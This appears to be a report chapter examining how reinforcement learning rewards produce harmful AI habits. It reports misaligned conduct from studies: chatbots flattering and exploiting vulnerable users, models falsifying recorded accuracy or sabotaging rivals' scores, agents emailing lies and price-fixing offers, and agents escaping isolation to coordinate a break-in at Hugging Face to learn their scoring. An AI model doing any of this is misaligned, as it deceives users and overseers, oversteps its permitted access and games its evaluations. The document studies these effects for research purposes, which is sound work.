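They used three environments. In Therapy Talk, the model is a chatbot that counsels people with problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot, and users ask about something harmful they haven't yet tried, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. In the third, users ask about politics.

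Half the users in each environment respond well to sensible, balanced answers. The other half want encouragement for a harmful choice or agreement with their politics, and they give higher rewards to models that comply. Their rewards don't account for what happens to them later, just as a monthly purchasing target doesn't account for a supplier's goodwill.

Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more a model encouraged or flattered users who wanted it to than users who didn't. A large gap means the model had learned to identify users it could exploit. The table shows how each model's largest gap during training correlated with its size and general capability, on a scale from −1 to 1.

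| Environment | Model size | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models exploited users less in Therapy Talk but more in the other two environments. To find out why, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step to make it more like Therapy Talk. Telling the models to act as therapists was enough to stop larger models from doing more harm than smaller ones. Larger models came close to doing less harm, as they had in Therapy Talk, only when the prompt also said which users were vulnerable and the researchers removed differences in the users' writing style.

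Larger models therefore seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable. They also seem better at detecting a person's desire for approval from their tone, and at exploiting that desire.

Size alone doesn't explain the protection in Therapy Talk. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as exploitative there as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as those two did little or no harm. Safety training may help by making harmful answers rare from the start, because this kind of reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already produces.

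Tests before training didn't reliably show which models would later behave badly. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with no gap between the two kinds of user, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting users more than the two smallest models did. A purchasing agent that behaves well before its hospital training could likewise start behaving badly during it.

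The models could earn high rewards without doing harm. In both advice environments, for example, asking the user questions also raised the reward. The users were simulated and the models fairly small, so results might differ with real people and larger models. But the experiment shows that rewarding a model for pleasing people can teach it to exploit some of them, even when there is no opponent in training.

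### Learning to search

Training on a harmless task can also change how a model responds to requests that the training never included. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer general-knowledge questions using a search engine. They used agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model on multi-step tasks that involve using tools or acting on an environment. The reward depended mainly on getting the right answer.

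The researchers then asked the models for help with crimes such as money laundering. The search-trained models usually refused about as firmly as the originals, which had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The two versions of Qwen scored 92.5 and 91.8 out of 100 for refusal. The search-trained version often looked up something harmless instead, such as the consequences of money laundering.

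The search-trained and original models behaved very differently when a short prompt made them search before they could refuse. The search-trained models sent a series of harmful queries, while the original models more often reworded the request into something safer.

Another language model rated how harmless these queries were, and the study's figure of 68.6% for Qwen models is the largest fall in that rating compared with the original model, not the share of criminal requests that the models fulfilled. When it could search the web, the search-trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases even without the special prompt.

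Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Searching with a query that closely repeats a question is a good way to find its answer, so training makes the model more likely to write such queries. The model then closely repeats criminal requests in its queries too. Over 200 training steps, the models got better at answering questions, while their queries under the special prompt became more harmful.

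This resembles the transfer that people fear from games, in which a habit that is harmless in training does damage in a new situation, except that this habit came from looking up facts. In Qwen it stayed mostly hidden until the prompt changed the order of events, so an evaluator who only checked whether the model refused would have missed it.

The researchers largely prevented the damage by changing the reward. They subtracted points when the model's internal signals at the start of a search resembled those that precede harmful searches. This returned the safety scores of a Qwen and a Llama model to their original levels with little loss of accuracy, even though the training still used only harmless questions. The damage therefore occurred because the original reward did not discourage harmful searches, rather than because the models learned to search.

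### Conduct that appears without special training

Some models take harmful actions as soon as a task gives them a reason to. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) monitored eight models for harmful actions while the models trained on ordinary coding problems. In one set of 36 scenarios, the prompt gave the model background information, for example that its developers might abandon it if it performed poorly, but never suggested doing anything harmful.

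Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took at least one harmful action, such as falsifying its recorded accuracy, in 74.4% of these cases. The other seven models' rates ranged from 3.3% to 29.2%. The coding training rewarded correct programs rather than tampering, so the behaviour probably came more from the prompt and what the models had learned earlier than from the coding reward.

The researchers also had three models train side by side and told them that only the most accurate would advance. In one example, the two weaker models inflated their own recorded scores, and the strongest lowered a rival's. Telling the models they were competing was apparently enough to make one harm a competitor.

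SPIRAL used the same Llama model in some of its game training. If that model tampered with files after training on games, researchers would need to know how often it did so beforehand to tell whether the games were responsible.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simulation closer to the hospital agent's work. In it, 13 leading models ran competing vending-machine businesses, typically four at a time, for a simulated year. Each agent bought stock, set prices and could email its competitors. Its instructions were to run a profitable business, and they neither forbade nor encouraged deception.

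Of the 2,583 emails between agents, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices, with false claims the most common. An agent's odds of sending such an email were 1.58 times as high when it was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high after receiving such an email itself. If an agent otherwise sent such emails 12.6% of the time, either condition would raise the rate to about 19%.

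An agent that lies when its shelves are nearly empty risks other people's trust to protect its business, and a hospital would worry about the same behavior in a purchasing agent. But Li and colleagues observed finished models, whose developers may have trained them on games among many other things, so the simulation can't show where the lying came from. To compare the honesty of two agents, researchers would also need to give them the same stock levels and incoming emails.

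### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and coordinated the attack.

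The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers.

Some agents also made sacrifices, running experiments that could give other agents useful information but put their own task at risk. Agents that acted as recruiters often approached those with little of their working budget left, which had less to lose. The benefit went to other agents, whereas one would expect a zero-sum game to teach an agent to treat others as opponents it has no reason to help.

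METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In its report, OpenAI traces much of it to rewards for ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the copy. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It also thinks the agents learned to share information partly because training had rewarded them for working together with an approved tool.

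The test itself made the problem worse. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join in. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into other systems in some cases fell more than a hundredfold.

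OpenAI's explanation doesn't require any training on games. But it rests on a review of past training, which can show that cheating and rewards for cheating occurred together, but not how the same model would have behaved without those rewards. Training a copy without them would be a stronger test.

### What a comparison group has to separate

Ordinary training and realistic tasks can produce misrepresentation, exploitation and cheating, so finding these in a game-trained agent doesn't show that they came from the games. The same caution applies to overspending, although none of these experiments measured whether a model wasted assets it knew would still be valuable.

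To measure what hospital training does by itself, researchers need to compare copies of a model that received it with copies that didn't. The table gives invented figures for how often each copy wastes an asset after being told the asset's value.

| | No hospital training | Hospital training |
|---|---|---|
| No game training | 5% | 20% |
| Game training | 8% | 22% |

The copy trained only on hospital tasks wastes assets 20% of the time, and the copy trained on both games and hospital tasks does so 22% of the time, so the games have added only 2 points. If the second rate were 35%, they would have added 15. Someone who tested only the copy with both kinds of training might blame the games for its waste.

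Detecting small effects would require many more decisions. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 140 independent decisions from each copy to distinguish 20% from 35%, but about 6,500 to distinguish 20% from 22%.

If the hospital reward doesn't count leftover assets, hospital training may teach every copy to waste them, which could hide any effect of the games. Researchers should repeat the experiment with a reward that does count them. If the copy without game training then learns to keep a reserve and the game-trained copy still wastes its own, the games have probably left a habit that hospital training didn't remove.

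Even a clear difference between the copies could come from skill rather than a habit of sacrifice. Game training can improve a model's reasoning, and more capable models exploited users more in two of the three environments that Eshuijs and colleagues studied. A game-trained agent might simply be better at finding gaps in the hospital's reward.

Comparing the game-trained agent with a copy trained on mathematics would rule this out only if the two reasoned equally well. Training another copy on the same games, but with the winners chosen at random, would show whether exposure to the games alone changes its behaviour. If only the copy rewarded for real victories wasted more assets, the reward for winning would be the most likely cause.

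The researchers would also have to train each copy several times, because results can vary between runs of the same training, as they did with Advantage Alignment in social dilemmas.

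## From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. In September 2023, AI agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Heron's agent had sometimes flown to within 100 feet of its opponents, while the agents in the real aircraft kept to pilots' safety rules. The agents in the real aircraft may never have learned this reckless habit, so the difference doesn't show that developers removed it.

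### What the contest rewarded

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest among eight teams. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the scoring in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their agent, built for Lockheed Martin, came second.

The simulated aircraft had no real guns. An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, for any d between 500 and 3,000, the damage per second was

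D = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so an agent gained more by getting closer. An agent won when its opponent ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

The simulator's reward counted only the damage an agent dealt. An agent had to survive to win, but it gained nothing from finishing with an undamaged aircraft, just as AlphaZero gained nothing from keeping its queen. The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe also has no penalty for a collision. A zero-sum score can't represent a collision properly, because if both aircraft are destroyed, the losses cancel out and the result looks like a draw.

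Heron's agent, Falco, accordingly turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, as the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported. Training rules forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict shots from ahead. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reported that the simulator enforced neither rule and that both aircraft routinely broke them. The human pilot, call sign Banger, still thought the rules had given him habits the AI could exploit.

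The simulator also gave Falco its opponent's exact position, an advantage no real pilot has. The organisers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), calls this unrealistic and attributes Falco's success largely to its aggressive and very accurate attacks from ahead.

Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, explained its attitude to risk in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. He said the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to limiting its own risk, so it would accept a 51% chance of a kill when the two aircraft met on equal terms. Suppose a kill is worth 1, losing one's own aircraft costs L, and breaking off is worth 0. If the agent either destroys its opponent or is destroyed, it should attack only when its chance of a kill is above

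L / (1 + L)

When L is 1, a 51% chance is enough. If the aircraft and its pilot are worth three times as much as the kill, the agent needs a chance above 75%. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to place more value on its own safety.

Falco destroyed 213 AI opponents during the contest and lost 16 times, so the risks it took usually succeeded. That record suggests it was skilful at taking risks more than indifferent to its own aircraft. However, the record doesn't account for some real dangers, such as flying into the debris of an aircraft that has just exploded. Banger said that in real combat against a single enemy, he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot.

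Heron did train one dangerous habit out of its agents before the final. They had been dropping below the altitude limit in almost half of their defensive fights, which lost them the match. When Banger took the last fight down to that limit, Falco stayed above it. The scoring penalized flying too low but not flying too close to other aircraft, and the agent had learned to avoid only the low flying.

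Lockheed Martin's agent gives more direct evidence that the reward shaped the style of flying. The agent, which also beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, switched between three separately trained policies. One was rewarded for getting behind its opponent, where the opponent couldn't shoot back. The other two were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The policies also trained from different starting positions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

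Falco probably trained on fewer dogfights than some reports suggest. The Batch's *AI Versus Ace* credits it with 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience, which would make each dogfight a tenth of a second long. Falco made about ten decisions a second, so the figure probably counts single decisions. Heron's own figure, reported in Aviation Week, is "at least 4 billion training examples", collected over about five weeks against a league of 102 different agents.

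### Rules for a real aircraft

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, all 21 flights took place before the dogfights. In those, the X-62A first flew defensively, then attacked, then met its opponent nose to nose. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI, but never had to during these fights.

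The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. At that closing speed, aircraft 100 feet apart would collide in about 0.06 seconds, less than the time between two of Falco's decisions.

The developers had added several rules since the contest. The Washington Times (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that nobody had yet trained the agent in the simulator to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Earlier simulations also left out limits on airframe strain, which the developers added before the live flights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) adds that the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot. According to the video, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

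Shield AI flew the agents, and in its *Autonomy for the World* an engineer recalls that pilots on early test flights found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. The engineers built this rule into the training, and the agent's precision and safety improved immediately.

Shield AI also expected its agents to win more than 90% of the fights they started with an advantage and to die in fewer than 10% of those they started at a disadvantage. The company therefore wanted to make them less aggressive without making them less skilled. We can't tell how well it succeeded, because the company gives no figures for the improvement and officials have kept the dogfight results secret.

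The aircraft may also partly explain the safe flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the X-62A has its own safety trip system, which lets teams update an agent and fly it again within hours. The count of 100,000 lines of software doesn't measure how much the agents changed, because a learned habit is stored in a network's parameters rather than in the code around it.

### Retrained or replaced

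DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes algorithms that progressed from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years. The same agents may not have made the whole transition, since the announcement names four developers that flew different algorithms: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

All four had links to the 2020 contest. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in it, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory had hosted it and built practice opponents. Shield AI had since bought Heron Systems (Edwards, 2021). The War Zone described a plan to take the contest's AI technology through to live aircraft. Methods from the contest therefore probably reached the X-62A, and some trained networks may have too.

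At least one of the agents was new. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that a team from the Air Force and MIT joined the program in 2022 and trained a new kind of network for live flight within six months. The Washington Times also reports that after the first flights, the developers brought in other agents and retrained them daily.

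The X-62A therefore carried a mixture of agents, and none of these accounts shows that Falco's network was one of them. If developers trained an agent with safety rules from the start, its good behaviour shows that the rules work, but not that they can erase a habit it already had.

Shield AI's closing-speed rule comes closest to a real correction, because its agents had already been too aggressive in flight. The engineers revised the agents between flights, which suggests that they kept training the same networks, but they may have trained new ones from scratch.

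Developers can also restrict what an agent does without changing what it has learned. In a later trial, EpiSci's agent flew a simulated enemy fighter against a human pilot, and the company showed it could limit the agent to behaviour useful for training beginners. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost", an EpiSci executive told The Batch. The agent combined learning with hand-written rules, so the restraint may have come from the rules.

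### A racing agent that rammed its rivals

Car racing offers a better-documented case. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that Sony trained for the racing game Gran Turismo. It earned reward for progress around the track and for gaining ground on nearby cars, and lost reward when they gained ground on it. This passing reward is zero-sum, but racing as a whole isn't, because a collision can hurt both drivers. If a human driver brakes slightly early and the agent runs into the car, the human can lose control and the agent can receive a penalty.

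Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, in July 2021, its developers raced it against expert players. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022), in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, recall that the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively. The experts warned that officials would throw drivers who raced this way out of the event.

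Until then, the developers had tried to penalize only collisions that the agent caused. Under every version of this rule, the agents found ways to hit other cars without a penalty. The new reward included a small penalty for any collision, whoever was at fault, and a larger one for hitting a car from behind. The larger penalty grew with the square of the difference in speed, so doubling the difference quadrupled the penalty. On the fastest track, the developers added an extra penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault.

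GT Sophy's team lost the July event to the human team, 70 points to 86. It had two collision infractions and a warning, while the humans had one infraction. After further improvements, it won the October rematch 104 to 52. It still received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

Wurman and colleagues also tested removing parts of the collision penalty. The agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and race officials judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This is stronger evidence than the X-62A flights provide, because the researchers deliberately changed the reward and compared the results.

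A very large penalty caused the opposite problem. One agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone. Agents also became too timid if they trained against aggressive opponents, and caused many collisions if they trained only against the game's built-in drivers. A developer who wants a purchasing agent to protect its reserves could similarly end up with one that refuses to spend anything, or one that behaves well only with the kinds of supplier it trained with.

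After changing the reward, however, MacAlpine and colleagues trained a new batch of agents instead of correcting the old one. Wurman and colleagues write that they typically trained GT Sophy from scratch. The better-behaved agents had therefore probably never learned to ram anyone. This case shows that a penalty in the reward can prevent a reckless habit, but it doesn't test whether later training can remove one.

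### Where nobody has trained the cost

An agent that has learned to keep 1,000 feet from its opponent in a dogfight may have learned that collisions are bad, or only that it loses reward when it gets too close to an enemy. It would fly the same safe dogfights either way, but which lesson it learned might affect its behaviour if it had to escort an airliner. The published accounts of the X-62A dogfights don't describe such a test.

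Behaviour learned in a simulator can carry over to a real aircraft. Aerospace America describes flights in 2025 in which agents trained in simplified, randomized simulations flew the X-62A to dodge simulated missiles. They mostly flew as expected but sometimes used manoeuvres that the pilots didn't recognize. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. But the agents had trained on the same task, so the flights tested whether behaviour carries over from simulation to reality, not from one task to another.

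DARPA (2026) reports that an AI agent has flown a standard F-16 fitted with new controls, and that the next program will prepare human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. An agent that takes a 51% chance in a duel risks only its own aircraft, but in a team it could also endanger the people flying beside it.

Racing would be an easy way to test whether a suppressed habit comes back. Researchers could train one agent without collision penalties and then retrain it with them, and train a second agent with the penalties from the start. Once both raced equally fast and cleanly, the researchers could add a slow safety car that neither had encountered before. If the retrained agent rammed it more often, its old habit would probably have survived, as early goals did in the maze agents that trained in two stages. If both rammed it equally often, the more likely explanation would be that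 the penalty had taught them to avoid only the cars they already knew.
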